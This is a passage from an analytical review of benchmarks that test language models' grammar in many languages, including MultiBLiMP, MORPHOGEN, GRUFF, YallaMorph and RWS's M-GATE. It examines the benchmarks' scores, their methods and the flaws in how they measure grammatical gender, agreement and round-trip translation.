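| Icelandic | 2,801 | 98.4 | 91.0 | 96.0 |
| Russian | 3,832 | 94.5 | 98.6 | 98.5 |
| English | 770 | 96.4 | 99.0 | 98.6 |

Northern Sami, spoken in the far north of Scandinavia, is the most striking case, with Llama 25 points behind the Goldfish model despite having 560 times as many parameters. The language's agreement rules are evidently learnable from a modest amount of text, so Llama's lower score must come from how it was trained. Its training data may have included too little Northern Sami or only poor text, or the other languages may have crowded it out, as the results of Mueller and colleagues suggest. Jumelet and colleagues could not distinguish between these explanations because Llama's training data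 is not public.

They suggest that regional models may serve speakers of neglected languages better than adding those languages to large multilingual models. The evidence supports this for grammar, but MultiBLiMP doesn't test knowledge or reasoning, and a model as small as Goldfish would do badly on the exams in INCLUDE 2.0.

Jumelet and colleagues also examined whether focusing on a language helps more in pretraining or in post-training. EuroLLM, which was pretrained on 35 mostly European languages, beat a Llama model of similar size in 19 of the 32 that MultiBLiMP covers (59%). Aya, whose post-training concentrated on 23 languages, beat a similar Llama model in 8 of the 18 covered (44%). They take this as a sign that pretraining matters more. With so few languages, though, the difference could be chance, and the models differ in many other ways.

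### Number, person and gender

For finite verbs, Llama's 70-billion-parameter version scored 87.4% on number, 91.2% on person and 91.1% on gender. Gemma's scores were almost identical. Each average covers a different set of languages (only 34 for gender), so the lower score for number may not mean that number agreement is harder.

A second regression gives a better comparison because it predicts the margin for each pair while controlling for the language's share of Common Crawl, sentence length and several other factors. Person agreement had the largest margins, probably because a first- or second-person subject is usually a pronoun such as "I" or "you", and a language has only a few of these. For number and gender, the model has to learn the features of thousands of nouns.

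In the same regression, margins were smaller for sentences to which the model assigned a low probability overall and for those with an attractor. Greater distance between subject and verb did not reduce margins, although it might be expected to make agreement harder. The model is also more likely to fail if the tokenizer splits the correct form into more pieces than the wrong one. This puts languages whose words the tokenizer splits badly at a disadvantage, even if the forms appeared in the model's training data.

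### What the scores leave out

Some of the low-resource languages are no longer spoken. Judging by their names, 14 of the 101 are ancient languages or earlier stages of modern ones, including Gothic, Hittite, Ancient Egyptian and Old French. The 70-billion-parameter Llama scored 75.4% in Gothic and Gemma only 55.9%. But these languages don't explain the low scores. Llama averaged 81% across the 14, the same as in the low-resource group as a whole, and leaving them out would raise Gemma's average for the group by less than a percentage point.

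Very small test sets are a bigger problem, because each language counts equally. Tupinambá, a language once spoken in Brazil, has nine pairs, and the 8-billion Llama got all nine wrong. Random guessing would do that only once in 512 tries, so something else probably contributed, such as the way the tokenizer splits the words. The same model scored 92% in Phrygian, an ancient language of Anatolia that survives only in inscriptions. It can hardly have learned Phrygian grammar, so some pairs must be solvable without it. People checked only a sample of the pairs, in a few languages.

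In the languages with the most text, the test is now too easy to separate good models from better ones. *Copy First, Translate Later* (2026) describes it as "fairly simple" because the Goldfish models average 95.8% on European languages. Harder parts of grammar can expose weaknesses that agreement doesn't. *BLiMPPI* (Güven, Rogers and colleagues, 2026) tests words such as "anymore", which normally require a negation or something similar, so "She drinks milk anymore" is wrong. Across the 28 languages in both tests, six models averaged 89.7% on BLiMPPI and 94.4% on MultiBLiMP. The difference was negligible for Gemma 3 but reached 11.3 points for OLMo 2.

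Tests of single languages give similar results. In Lithuanian, models score between 83.2% and 98.5% on MultiBLiMP. *Evaluating The Syntactic Knowledge of Language Models on Lithuanian* (Jakubauskaitė, 2026) tests 31 grammatical phenomena, many of them difficult even for native speakers, and models found this test considerably harder. For Romanian, *BLiMP-RO* (2026) covers 50 phenomena. Models did well overall but had persistent trouble with binding (the rules for what a word like "himself" can refer to) and with questions that move a word out of its usual place.

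MultiBLiMP also can't cover languages without subject-verb agreement, so Chinese, Japanese and Vietnamese are missing. Indo-European languages are heavily over-represented.

A model that chooses correctly between two sentences may still write the wrong one. With the invented numbers for the keys and the cabinet, the model passes because "are" has a probability of 12% and "is" only 5%. But chatbots usually pick each token partly at random, in proportion to its probability. If this model were writing the sentence itself, it would write "is" in about 29% (5/17) of the cases where it used one of the two verbs.

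It is uncertain how well the scores predict a model's writing. *The Interlingua Hypothesis* (2026) compares a Llama model's margins on MultiBLiMP with the quality of its translations in 18 languages. The margins explained about 32% of the variation in translation quality between languages. Scores on the MMLU exam explained about 60%, though across 23 languages. Both correlations probably arise partly because more training text improves grammar, exam results and translation.

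The test also leaves out most of the gender errors in the example "I was tired and I went home". It doesn't include adjectives, so it would not catch a wrong form of *fatigué* ("tired"). It can't include *je suis rentré* ("I went home") when the speaker is a woman either, because the sentence is grammatical in itself and there is no minimal pair to build. A model could therefore score 100% in French and still use masculine forms for every female speaker.

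## Rewriting a sentence for a speaker of the other gender: MORPHOGEN

A test can detect a masculine form wrongly used for a woman speaker only if it specifies the speaker's gender. *MORPHOGEN* (Aggarwal, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) does this for French, Arabic and Hindi. A model receives a first-person sentence and must rewrite it as if a speaker of the other gender had said it. The model must change only the words that refer to the speaker and return only the new sentence. The instructions are in the same language as the sentence and include no worked examples.

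Before MORPHOGEN, Alhafni, Habash and Bouamor trained a specialised system to rewrite Arabic sentences for the other gender, treating the task as a kind of grammar correction (*Gender-Aware Reinflection using Linguistically Enhanced Neural Models*, 2020). MORPHOGEN tests whether general-purpose models can do the task on request. Aggarwal and colleagues wrote new sentences for the test because most sentences in real transcripts would be the same whether a man or a woman said them, and because existing collections such as MT-GenEval have no first-person sentences.

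### How the three languages mark the speaker's gender

The same four English sentences show how much the languages differ. Each cell gives the man's form and then the woman's.

| English | French | Arabic | Hindi |
|---|---|---|---|
| I work | *travaille* (same) | *aʿmalu* (same) | *kartā / kartī* |
| I went | *allé / allée* | *dhahabtu* (same) | *gayā / gayī* |
| I am tired | *fatigué / fatiguée* | *mutʿab / mutʿaba* | *thakā / thakī* |
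| I am a teacher | *enseignant / enseignante* | *muʿallim / muʿallima* | *śikṣak / śikṣikā* |

Arabic first-person verbs have the same form for men and women, so a speaker's gender shows on adjectives, participles and nouns for jobs or roles. French verbs show it only in tenses that use a participle with *être*. Hindi verbs often show it even in the present tense, so many sentences reveal the speaker's gender in Hindi but not in French or Arabic.

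The languages also differ in how predictable the forms are. Most Hindi changes replace *-ā* with *-ī*. Arabic usually adds *-a* in the singular but has separate masculine and feminine plurals. French adds *-e* to many words, leaves others unchanged, and changes the ending of some, such as *acteur* ("actor"), which becomes *actrice*.

Aggarwal and colleagues wrongly state that Hindi possessives mark the gender of the owner. The word for "my" agrees with the thing owned, so men and women both say *merī kitāb* ("my book"). If the test sentences contain this mistake, a model could lose points for correct Hindi.

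### Making and checking the sentence pairs

The researchers listed 12 to 14 grammatical rules for each language, on subjects such as tense, adjectives, job titles and sentences about two people. They wrote a template for each rule, such as "I am a" followed by an occupation. OpenAI's GPT-4o-mini then turned the templates into varied English sentences set in classrooms, therapy sessions, politics and other contexts. The researchers used machine translation for the first drafts in the other languages, with Meta's NLLB-200 for French, xAI's Grok-3 for Arabic, and GPT-4o-mini and IndicTrans2 for Hindi.

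Eight bilingual students aged 18 to 21 threw out the bad sentences and corrected the rest by hand, writing one version for a male speaker and one for a female speaker. The gendered words in a pair are those that differ between the two versions. Words that describe anyone other than the speaker had to stay the same in both.

| | French | Arabic | Hindi |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sentences generated | 16,415 | 5,413 | 10,248 |
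| Sentences discarded | 6,416 | 2,694 | 2,638 |
| Pairs kept | 9,999 | 2,719 | 7,610 |
| Average words per sentence | 26.8 | 12.3 | 15.5 |
| Average gendered words per sentence | 1.78 | 2.02 | 1.43 |

The paper lists the numbers of discarded Arabic and Hindi sentences the other way round, but the totals add up only in the order given here. Half of the Arabic sentences were discarded, compared with a quarter of the Hindi ones.

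Finally, two students independently judged whether each pair was valid. They approved 97% on average and agreed with each other on 95%. Two people who each approved 97% of pairs at random would agree on about 94%, so this agreement is only weak evidence that their judgments are reliable. The two figures imply that at least one student rejected about 5.5% of the pairs, while both rejected only about 0.4%. If the pairs that only one student rejected were valid, nearly all the data is sound. If each student missed most of the faulty pairs that the other caught, faulty pairs are probably more common than 5.5%. That many faulty pairs would hardly matter for a model that scores 40%, but they would make it hard to compare models that score above 90%.

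### Measuring a rewrite

Suppose a man writes *Je suis rentré seul et fatigué, mais mon collègue est resté* ("I went home alone and tired, but my colleague stayed"). For a woman, three words have to change. An invented model changes two of them, misses the third, and adds a feminine ending to the verb that belongs to the colleague:

| Man's version | Correct for a woman | Model's output | Result |
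|---|---|---|---|
| rentré | rentrée | rentrée | right |
| seul | seule | seule | right |
| fatigué | fatiguée | fatigué | missed change |
| resté | resté | restée | needless change |

Sentence accuracy is the share of gendered words that the model got right, here 2 out of 3, or 67%. It ignores the needless change because *resté* isn't a gendered word in this pair. To penalise such changes, Aggarwal and colleagues use an overlap score called GIoU (gender intersection over union), which they adapted from a measure in image recognition:

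GIoU = gendered words the model got right / words that are gendered, wrong or both

In the example, three words are gendered and one more is wrong, so the score is 2/4, or 50%. The researchers average both scores over all sentences.

Corpus accuracy is the share of gendered words the model gets right across all sentences. If the model also got the only gendered word in a second sentence right, its average sentence accuracy would be 83% (the mean of 67% and 100%), but its corpus accuracy would be 75% (three of four words). All 15 models in the study had lower corpus accuracy than sentence accuracy in all three languages, which means they did worse on sentences with several gendered words.

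A model that returned every sentence unchanged would score zero on all of these measures. Low scores are therefore easier to interpret here than on multiple-choice exams or minimal pairs, where guessing earns points.

### Results for 15 models

The table shows corpus accuracy, in per cent, for six of the models:

| Model | French | Arabic | Hindi |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2-2B | 37.5 | 14.1 | 65.4 |
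| Llama 3.1-8B | 81.8 | 45.5 | 89.2 |
| Phi-4 (14 billion parameters) | 87.7 | 66.2 | 95.1 |
| Gemma 3-27B | 79.6 | 74.7 | 82.6 |
| Llama 3.3-70B | 76.1 | 64.4 | 91.4 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 90.3 | 80.3 | 93.4 |

Arabic was the hardest language for every model except the very small Qwen 2.5-0.5B, which failed almost completely in all three languages. GPT-4o-mini, the best model in Arabic, got one in five gendered words wrong. A typical Arabic sentence in the test has two gendered words, so if the model's errors were independent, it would get both right about 64% of the time.

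Nearly every model did better in Hindi than in French, although French has far more text online. Hindi's regular endings and fewer gendered words per sentence probably help. But the comparison is loose, because the French sentences are almost twice as long and the researchers generated separate English originals for each language. They also attribute the lower French scores to the size of the French set, which can't be right, because adding more sentences of the same kind doesn't lower a percentage.

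Larger models usually did better, most clearly in Arabic, where Gemma 2 scored 14% with 2 billion parameters and 45% with 9 billion. However, Microsoft's Phi-4 beat the 70-billion-parameter Llama in all three languages with a fifth of the parameters. In French, the 8-billion-parameter Llama got more gendered words right than the 70-billion one, though it also made more needless changes.

All of these models are old by now, and none was among the strongest available when the paper came out. GPT-4o-mini may also have had an advantage because it wrote the English originals and some of the Hindi translations, but the scores show little sign of one. In Hindi, where it contributed most to the data, Phi-4 beat it on corpus accuracy and Llama 3.3-70B beat it on the overlap score. The test is also artificial because the instruction states the gender. People chatting with a model rarely state their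 gender, so the model has to infer it from forms such as *fatiguée* in their messages.

### Sentences about two people

Models did well on simple adjectives and much worse when the sentence contained indirect speech, another person or a construction like "What I am is tired". Another person makes the task particularly hard because the model has to work out which words refer to whom. Aggarwal and colleagues call it gender interference when a model also changes the words that refer to the other person.

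MORPHOGEN looks closely at three Llama models. The 3-billion-parameter model often failed to change even the words that refer to the speaker. The 8-billion model usually changed those but also changed the other person's gender, as in the invented example *mon collègue est restée*. The 70-billion model changed only the speaker's gender in every example examined.

MORPHOGEN also treats a large difference between sentence accuracy and the overlap score as a sign of interference. In French the difference was 15 points for the 8-billion-parameter Llama and 4 for the 70-billion one, and in Hindi it was 9 and 1, but in Arabic it was about 7 for both. The overlap score also drops if a model adds a word or swaps one for a synonym, so a difference can arise without any confusion about gender. In Hindi, Phi-4 got 97% of the gendered words in an average sentence right but had an overlap score of only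 83%. We would have to read its sentences to tell whether it was changing other people's gender or only rewording.

A woman who asks a chatbot to rewrite a letter in her own voice may get one that also refers to her male colleague as a woman, and in a long letter she may not notice.

### Which direction is harder

Aggarwal and colleagues report a separate sentence accuracy for each direction of rewriting, with the labels M and F, and subtract F from M. Some of the gaps are large:

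| Model and language | M | F | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.3-70B, French | 88.3 | 73.2 | +15.2 |
| Qwen 3-32B, Arabic | 62.6 | 50.6 | +11.9 |
| GPT-4o-mini, Arabic | 77.5 | 88.1 | −10.6 |
| Gemma 3-4B, Hindi | 63.8 | 78.1 | −14.3 |
| Llama 3.2-3B, Hindi | 20.6 | 85.2 | −64.7 |

MORPHOGEN interprets a positive gap as masculine bias. On that view, Llama 3.3-70B favours masculine forms in French, and Llama 3.2-3B strongly favours feminine forms in Hindi. This follows only if M is the score for rewriting a woman's sentence as a man's, but the paper formally defines M as the score for turning masculine into feminine. If the definition is correct, Llama 3.3-70B is better at writing feminine forms in French, and Llama 3.2-3B gets only about one in five feminine forms right in Hindi.

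The rest of the paper has evidence for both readings. Its tables explain M as "male", and the researchers say that Gemma 3-4B often wrote feminine forms in Hindi when the target was masculine. These details fit their interpretation of the gap. But the researchers also say that Llama 3.2-3B often fell back on standard forms regardless of the speaker's gender. If "standard" means masculine, the model should have had trouble writing feminine forms, which fits the formal definition.

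So the numbers support the claim that many models do worse in one direction, sometimes by a wide margin, but not a claim about which gender they favour. The models don't all lean the same way, whatever M stands for, since 29 of the 45 gaps are positive and 16 are negative. The largest gap in French belongs to Llama 3.3-70B, the largest open-weight model in the test, which contradicts the paper's suggestion that gaps shrink towards zero as models grow.

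Even if the labels were settled, the gap would measure only how well a model follows an instruction to write as a man or as a woman. The best evidence on what a model writes without such an instruction comes from translation.

### Masculine defaults in translation

A system that translates "I am happy" into Italian has to choose between *contento* and *contenta*. *ConGA* (Rescigno, Vanmassenhove and Monti, 2026), which gives this example, found that two small models overused the masculine. *Gender-specific Machine Translation with Large Language Models* (Sánchez, Andrews and colleagues, 2023) cites a 2018 study in which Google Translate chose masculine forms far more often than US population figures would predict. *Gender-Neutral Machine Translation Strategies in Practice* (Dawkins, Nejadgholi and Lo, 2025) tested 21 systems from English into Spanish, Czech and Icelandic, and most used the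 masculine when the speaker's gender was unknown. When "I" or "you" left the gender open, none became noticeably more likely to choose neutral wording, even though neutral adjectives were often available. Five systems did so, in one language each, when the text called the speaker "they". Claude 3.5's share of neutral wording in Icelandic, for example, rose from 22% to 40%. The preference for the masculine also appears when the source language isn't English. *Gender Bias in MT for a Genderless Language* (2026) reports it in translations of job titles from Basque, which has no grammatical gender. One remedy is to request both versions, as Sánchez and colleagues did with Llama 2, whose translations were about as good as those of a dedicated translation system.

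### Pronouns in German

A German noun for a person usually shows the person's gender, which gives a model more help than a first-person sentence does. *Die Tierärztin* is a female vet and *der Tierarzt* a male one, and the matching pronouns are *sie* ("she") and *er* ("he"). In *GRUFF*, Mewes, Lauscher and Gautam (2026) tested whether models choose the matching pronoun. They left a gap in sentences such as *Die Tierärztin sagte, dass ___ an Wochenenden nicht arbeitet* ("The vet said that ___ doesn't work weekends") and compared the probabilities that a model gave to *er*, *sie*, and two new pronouns that some non-binary people use, *xier* and *en*. The nouns also came in two gender-neutral forms, such as *dier Tierarzt\*in*.

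The method resembles a minimal pair with four options, except that Mewes and colleagues averaged the log-probabilities over the tokens, whereas MultiBLiMP sums them. This way, a rare word like *xier* doesn't score lower merely because the tokenizer splits it into more pieces. They tested four small models that fill gaps in text and three models that generate text, including Llama 3.3-70B.

With no other context, the models matched *er* and *sie* to the noun almost perfectly. For gender-neutral nouns, they almost never chose the new pronouns *xier* or *en*, even though either counted as correct. They could reuse a new pronoun when an earlier sentence had introduced the person with it. A model is therefore likely to get the pronoun wrong for someone who uses *xier* until the text supplies it.

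The good results were fragile. The researchers added up to five sentences about a second person with a different pronoun, and accuracy fell sharply for every pronoun. Most errors repeated the second person's pronoun, much like the interference in MORPHOGEN but in the opposite direction, from the other person to the one in question. Native-level readers had no trouble, and three annotators filled all 600 of their sample gaps correctly. These are the models' average scores with an introduction and between zero and five distracting sentences:

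| Pronoun | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| *er* | 66.5% |
| *sie* | 63.2% |
| *xier* | 66.7% |
| *en* | 23.5% |

The difference between *er* and *sie* was not statistically significant, whereas in an earlier English test models handled "he" significantly better than "she". Mewes and colleagues suggest that German nouns and articles give the model repeated cues to the person's gender. If so, richer agreement can make a model fairer, though it also gives the model more chances to make errors. The evidence is thin because the study used only seven models and artificial sentences, and it included no models with extensive post-training, the kind most people use.

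These results are compatible with MORPHOGEN's. In GRUFF the noun shows the gender and the model only has to rank four options, whereas in MORPHOGEN the model has to find every word that must change and write the new forms itself.

### Newer models and other word forms

*YallaMorph* (Reda, Khalifa and colleagues, 2026) gives the best indication of how newer models handle Arabic word forms. It tested OpenAI's GPT-5.4 and Google's Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, among others, on over 660,000 items. Each item gives a dictionary form, its meaning and a list of features, such as feminine, plural and past tense, and asks for the matching word. With ten examples in the prompt, GPT-5.4 got 67.0% right and Gemini 60.7%, not counting errors in the short-vowel marks that ordinary Arabic text leaves out. Counting those errors, the scores were 51.9% and 49.7%.

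The difficulty of the test explains part of this. For about 60% of the items, the correct answer is a form that never occurs in a large frequency list of Arabic words. For another 13%, the requested form doesn't exist, and the correct answer is to say so. For example, *maktab* ("office") has no feminine, and adding the usual ending gives *maktaba*, which means "library". GPT-5.4 got only 12.5% of these items right because it usually produced a form anyway. Without them, its score would be about 75%. On adjectives with nothing attached, the part of the test closest to MORPHOGEN, it scored 88.7%.

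Reda and colleagues used a program that analyses Arabic words to check which of the requested features each answer had. GPT-5.4 was still weakest on person, gender and number, which it got right in 55.2% of cases, compared with at least 73% for each of the other groups of features, such as tense or case. The 55.2% figure doesn't separate gender from person and number. Models developed specifically for Arabic did much worse than GPT-5.4 overall, and the best of them, Fanar-2-27B, scored 36.5%.

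*IMPACT*, by Saeed, Vehvilainen and colleagues at Apple, covers a wider range of languages. It tested eight models in Arabic, Russian, Finnish, Turkish and Hebrew with short, automatically generated checks of single grammar rules. Some of the rules run against what a model would probably predict. In Arabic, the numbers from three to ten take the opposite gender to the noun they count, so "three boys" needs the feminine-looking *thalāthat* and "three girls" the shorter *thalāth*. The models did well in English but struggled with the other languages and with uncommon patterns. Step-by-step reasoning sometimes lowered their scores, and they had the most trouble judging sentences that contained an error.

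## Finding grammatical errors in 30 languages: M-GATE

Burkert and colleagues released the M-GATE benchmark in August 2026 with results for 53 models from 13 companies. It has two main tasks. In one, a model judges whether a sentence contains an error, which the models in IMPACT did poorly on. In the other, a model translates English sentences into another language and back.

In the grammar task, the model reads a sentence and answers "Yes" or "No" to an English question about whether the sentence has any grammar or spelling issues. Unlike MultiBLiMP, M-GATE works with any chatbot and includes languages without subject-verb agreement, such as Chinese, Japanese and Thai. However, a wrong answer doesn't prove that the model lacks the knowledge. Burkert and colleagues cite Jennifer Hu and Roger Levy (2023), who found that yes-or-no answers can understate the grammar a model has learned.

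Burkert, Peljak-Łapińska and Zelený all work for RWS, a British language-services company that gains if buyers believe that general chatbots are weak at languages. RWS launched its own AI translation system, Language Weaver Pro, in March 2026 (RWS, 2026). In RWS's *AI's language gap is closing*, the head of its TrainAI division, which built M-GATE, argues that human validation is "more critical than ever". The paper describes its methods in detail and includes a control that undercuts its own most striking result. But RWS keeps the test sentences private to prevent them from ending up in training data, so outsiders can't rerun the test.

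### Sentences written to fool models

For each language, three professional linguists wrote sentences, about half of which contained a grammatical error. They entered each one into an app that tested it on five models: Gemini 3 Flash, GPT-4o, Llama 4 Maverick, Grok 4.1 Fast and DeepSeek V3.1. A sentence qualified only if at least two of the five misjudged it. Burkert and colleagues left out the strongest models so that the test wouldn't be tuned to those models' weaknesses.

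RWS paid the linguists only for sentences that qualified, which gave them a reason to submit doubtful ones. To catch these, the other two linguists for the language reviewed every sentence, and one objection was enough to remove it. About one in six failed. That left 110 to 140 sentences per language, from which the researchers kept the 50 hardest with an error and the 50 hardest without one.

These two examples come from sentences that the researchers published because they are not part of the scored test. Three of the five models got each one wrong.

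| Language | Sentence, with the error in bold | Meaning | Correct form |
|---|---|---|---|
| Finnish | Meidän piti mennä **Thaimaaseen**. | We were supposed to go to Thailand. | Thaimaahan |
| Czech | Musíme se vyvarovat **těmto zbytečným chybám** v budoucnu. | We must avoid these unnecessary mistakes in the future. | těchto zbytečných chyb |

The Finnish ending for "to" or "into" depends on the shape of the word. Longer words that end in a long vowel usually take *-seen*, so *vapaa* ("free") becomes *vapaaseen*, but the one-syllable *maa* ("land") becomes *maahan*. *Thaimaa* ("Thailand") is a compound of *maa*, so it becomes *Thaimaahan*.

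Czech has two common verbs for "avoid" that take objects in different cases (forms that show a noun's role in the sentence). *Vyhnout se* takes the dative and *vyvarovat se* the genitive, but the example uses *vyvarovat se* with the dative. The three words for "these unnecessary mistakes" agree with one another, so a model that checked only agreement would miss the error.

The sentences without errors are tricky because they sound wrong. tcworld's *How well do AI models really master different languages?* gives an English example: "Everything I told you is what I thought I had said I would."

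### Scoring with the Matthews correlation coefficient

Burkert and colleagues score the answers with the Matthews correlation coefficient (MCC), which runs from −1 (every answer wrong) through 0 (no better than chance) to +1 (every answer right):

MCC = (TP × TN − FP × FN) / √((TP + FP) × (TP + FN) × (TN + FP) × (TN + FN))

TP is the number of faulty sentences that the model flags, and FN the number that it passes as correct. TN is the number of clean sentences that it passes, and FP the number that it wrongly flags. Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro flagged 78% of the faulty sentences and passed 58% of the clean ones. For a set of 100, that gives:

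| | Flagged | Passed |
|---|---|---|
| 50 faulty sentences | 39 (TP) | 11 (FN) |
| 50 clean sentences | 21 (FP) | 29 (TN) |

The numerator is 39 × 29 − 21 × 11 = 900, and the denominator is √(60 × 50 × 50 × 40), or about 2,449, so the MCC is about 0.37. The published figure is 0.36 because it is the average of the scores for each language. The model got 68 of the 100 sentences right. On a balanced set like this one, the MCC is roughly twice the amount by which accuracy exceeds 50%.

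A model that gives the same answer every time gets half the sentences right but has an MCC of zero. (The formula would divide by zero, so the researchers set the score to 0 by convention.)

### Most models score near zero

Gemini 3.1 Pro and Claude Fable 5 had the best score, 0.36. The median model scored −0.02, and 29 of the 53 models were at or below chance even with their best settings. Qwen 3-235B had the lowest score, −0.34, which means it was wrong on about two sentences in three.

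Models can score below zero because the linguists chose sentences that models had got wrong, and a model that makes similar errors tends to get them wrong too. Random guessing would score about zero. To measure the effect, Burkert and colleagues rescored the models on sentences that had qualified without counting a given company's panel model. Meta's models gained 0.11 relative to the others, and those of DeepSeek and xAI gained 0.07 each. Google's gained only 0.02 and OpenAI's lost 0.01, so the choice of panel hardly affected the scores of the companies with the strongest models.

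A score near zero is therefore hard to interpret. Mistral Large 3 scored exactly 0.00 in 19 of the 20 languages in the top two tiers, so it probably gave the same answer to nearly every sentence. It still ranks 34th of 82 model versions (many models were tested with and without step-by-step reasoning), ahead of GPT-5.5 without reasoning, which scored −0.07.

Most models were also more likely to miss an error than to flag a clean sentence. On average they missed 56% of the errors and wrongly flagged 46% of the clean sentences. Burkert and colleagues suggest that models learn to accept mistakes that native speakers often make, because the training text contains many of them. In most languages, the linguists found it harder to write clean sentences that models would wrongly flag than faulty ones that models would pass, which supports this. But the models' bias towards missing errors is small,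 and the two best models don't show it. Gemini 3.1 Pro missed only 22% of the errors but wrongly flagged 42% of the clean sentences, so a proofreader built on it would be more likely to raise false alarms than to miss errors in tricky sentences.

### The same models on ordinary errors

The researchers then tested five model versions on 541 sentences that linguists had written and approved but that were not included in the benchmark. Each had been misjudged by at most one of the five panel models.

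| Model | MCC on the benchmark | MCC on ordinary errors |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 0.36 | 0.94 |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 0.30 | 0.91 |
| GPT-5.5, high reasoning effort | 0.18 | 0.90 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 0.36 | 0.89 |
| GPT-5.4 | −0.16 | 0.68 |

On a balanced set, a score of 0.94 corresponds to about 97% accuracy and 0.68 to about 84%. GPT-5.4 scored below chance on the benchmark but judged most ordinary sentences correctly. The low benchmark scores therefore show that linguists can find sentences in every language that current models misjudge, not that the models are unable to spot grammatical errors.

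However, the control is also biased, because its sentences were meant to trick the models but fooled at most one on the panel, so they are probably easier than average. With only about 18 sentences per language, it is also too small to show whether the models do equally well in German and in Dzongkha. Neither set measures how often a model would miss the errors people actually make. Tests based on real writing cover fewer languages. MultiGED-2023 used texts by language learners in five, and Språkbanken's *Shared task on Multilingual Grammatical Error Correction* covers 12, all European.

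RWS announced the benchmark on 25 August 2026 under the headline *Frontier AI models score worse than a coin flip on grammar* (2026), followed by the words "in some languages". The headline is accurate for the trick sentences. tcworld reported the launch without mentioning the control, so its readers could easily conclude that chatbots can't judge everyday grammar.

### Why grammar scores don't compare languages

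Each language has its own 100 sentences, the hardest that three particular linguists could find. There is no common scale for comparing the difficulty of, for example, a Finnish case ending and a Khmer counting word. Nearly all models scored at or below chance in Japanese, Polish, Khmer, Tagalog and Fijian, while most scored above chance in Nepali, Albanian, Indonesian, Brazilian Portuguese and Kinyarwanda. Japanese has about 2,000 times as many pages in Common Crawl as Kinyarwanda, so these results are very unlikely to reflect how well models know the two languages.

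Some sets may also contain unintended clues. In Kinyarwanda, the faulty sentences have a median length of 24 characters and the clean ones 54. Labelling every sentence under 39 characters faulty would be right for 90 of the 100 sentences. Burkert and colleagues looked for signs that models used such a shortcut in the four languages where it would work best. They found none, which makes sense because a model sees one sentence at a time and can't learn the pattern.

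Comparing models within one language is sound, but 100 sentences give a margin of error of about ten percentage points. At the models' usual settings, which include some randomness, the best and worst of three runs in a language typically differed by 22 points, so the main results come from runs with the randomness turned almost completely off.

### Translating there and back

The translation task does allow comparisons between languages, because every language gets the same 100 English sentences. The model translates a sentence into, say, Fijian. In a separate request, it receives only the Fijian and translates it back into English. Three LLM judges (small models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google) then score how much of the original meaning remains, from 1 (almost none) to 5 (all of it). The researchers average the three scores and rescale the result to between 0 and 1. The main results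 use the 50 sentences that were hardest for strong models.

In this method, called round-trip translation, the judges only compare English with English. This avoids using LLM judges in languages with little text, where they are unreliable, and nobody needs to write a reference translation in a language such as Fijian. To check the judges, three professional linguists scored 300 of the round trips. The linguists' average scores and the judges' average scores had a correlation of 0.78, slightly higher than the 0.71 between individual linguists. The judges favoured models from their own companies by only 0.025 points on the five-point scale.

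The sentences contain meaning that is easily lost. In "He thinks he's a real Casanova, but he's more of a Walter Mitty", the point depends on knowing that Casanova is a seducer and Walter Mitty a daydreamer. Describing two people of the same gender was the most reliable way to cause errors in strong models, because only the context shows whom each "he" or "she" refers to. The models' output usually preserved the events but often did not preserve who did what.

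Harold Somers raised the standard objection to the method in 2005. A bad translation can come back as good English if two errors cancel out, and a good translation can be spoiled on the way back. Older systems could also leave a difficult word untranslated, so it came back unchanged. The evidence since then is more favourable. Milam Aiken and Mina Park found in 2010 that round-trip quality tends to rise with people's ratings of the one-way translation. Skorobogat, Prabhu and Bethge (2026), in *Round-Trip Translation Reveals What Frontier Multilingual Benchmarks Miss*, compared models' round-trip scores with their ratings on LMArena, a site where people vote on chatbots' answers. The two rankings had a correlation of 0.94. For exam scores from the first version of INCLUDE, the correlation was −0.26, so they did not predict which models people preferred. The comparison covers only six versions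 of three open models and seven languages with plenty of text, so it gives little evidence about whether round trips work for Fijian.

Round-trip translation also hides many of the errors that MultiBLiMP and MORPHOGEN were designed to catch. Suppose a model translates a woman's "I was tired and I went home" into French with the masculine *fatigué* and *rentré*. Translating the French back into English produces the original sentence, and the judges give it full marks. A high score shows that the meaning was preserved, but the intermediate translation may still be ungrammatical or wrong for the speaker.

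### Translation quality and web share

The best model, GPT-5.5 with high reasoning effort, scored 0.82 across the 29 languages, and the worst, Nemotron 3 Super, scored 0.40. The differences between languages were larger. These are averages over all models:

| Language | Share of Common Crawl pages | Translation score |
|---|---|---|
| German | 5.98% | 0.88 |
| French | 4.61% | 0.87 |
| Brazilian Portuguese | 2.53% | 0.89 |
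| Maltese | 0.003% | 0.74 |
| Guarani | 0.001% | 0.31 |
| Quechua | 0.001% | 0.30 |
| Fijian | 0.0001% | 0.29 |

German's score is equivalent to about 4.5 on the judges' five-point scale. Fijian's is equivalent to about 2.2, which means that a substantial part of the meaning was missing or wrong.

Across all 29 languages, the correlation between the score and the logarithm of the Common Crawl share was 0.86, so web share accounts for about three quarters of the variation between languages. On a logarithmic scale, an increase from 0.01% to 0.1% counts as much as one from 1% to 10%. The correlation was also 0.86 among the ten Indo-European languages alone and 0.84 among the other 19, so the overall figure doesn't seem to be inflated by related languages having similar amounts of text.

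The correlation doesn't prove that more text would raise the scores. Languages with many web pages also tend to get more attention in post-training, and some languages may be harder to translate from English because of features such as complex word forms. Maltese shows that the number of web pages isn't the only factor. It is an official EU language, and Burkert and colleagues suggest that carefully translated text and steady public investment make up for its small share of the web. If they are right, a modest amount of good parallel text (the same documents in two languages) could help other small languages too.

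Skorobogat and colleagues found a similar drop with a harsher test that translates each English text through a chain of four languages and back into English. The strongest open models scored above 88 out of 100 on chains of high-resource languages and below 50 on chains of low-resource ones.

Newer models are narrowing the gap. Burkert and colleagues fitted a trend line through the scores of models released between May 2024 and June 2026. On this line, the average for the ten languages with the least support rose by about half, from 0.33 to 0.51. The average for the best-supported languages rose only from 0.82 to 0.85, partly because they had little room to improve. The start of the trend is uncertain because the set includes few models from before 2025. tcworld reported that quality in low-resource languages had "roughly doubled", which fits the best recent models, at about 0.74, but not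 the trend line.

### When reasoning helps and when it hurts

Step-by-step reasoning improved translation in all 27 comparisons of the same model with and without it, by 0.05 on average. It also helped most models with grammar. GPT-5.5 rose from −0.07 to 0.18, and GPT-5.4 from −0.16 to 0.07.

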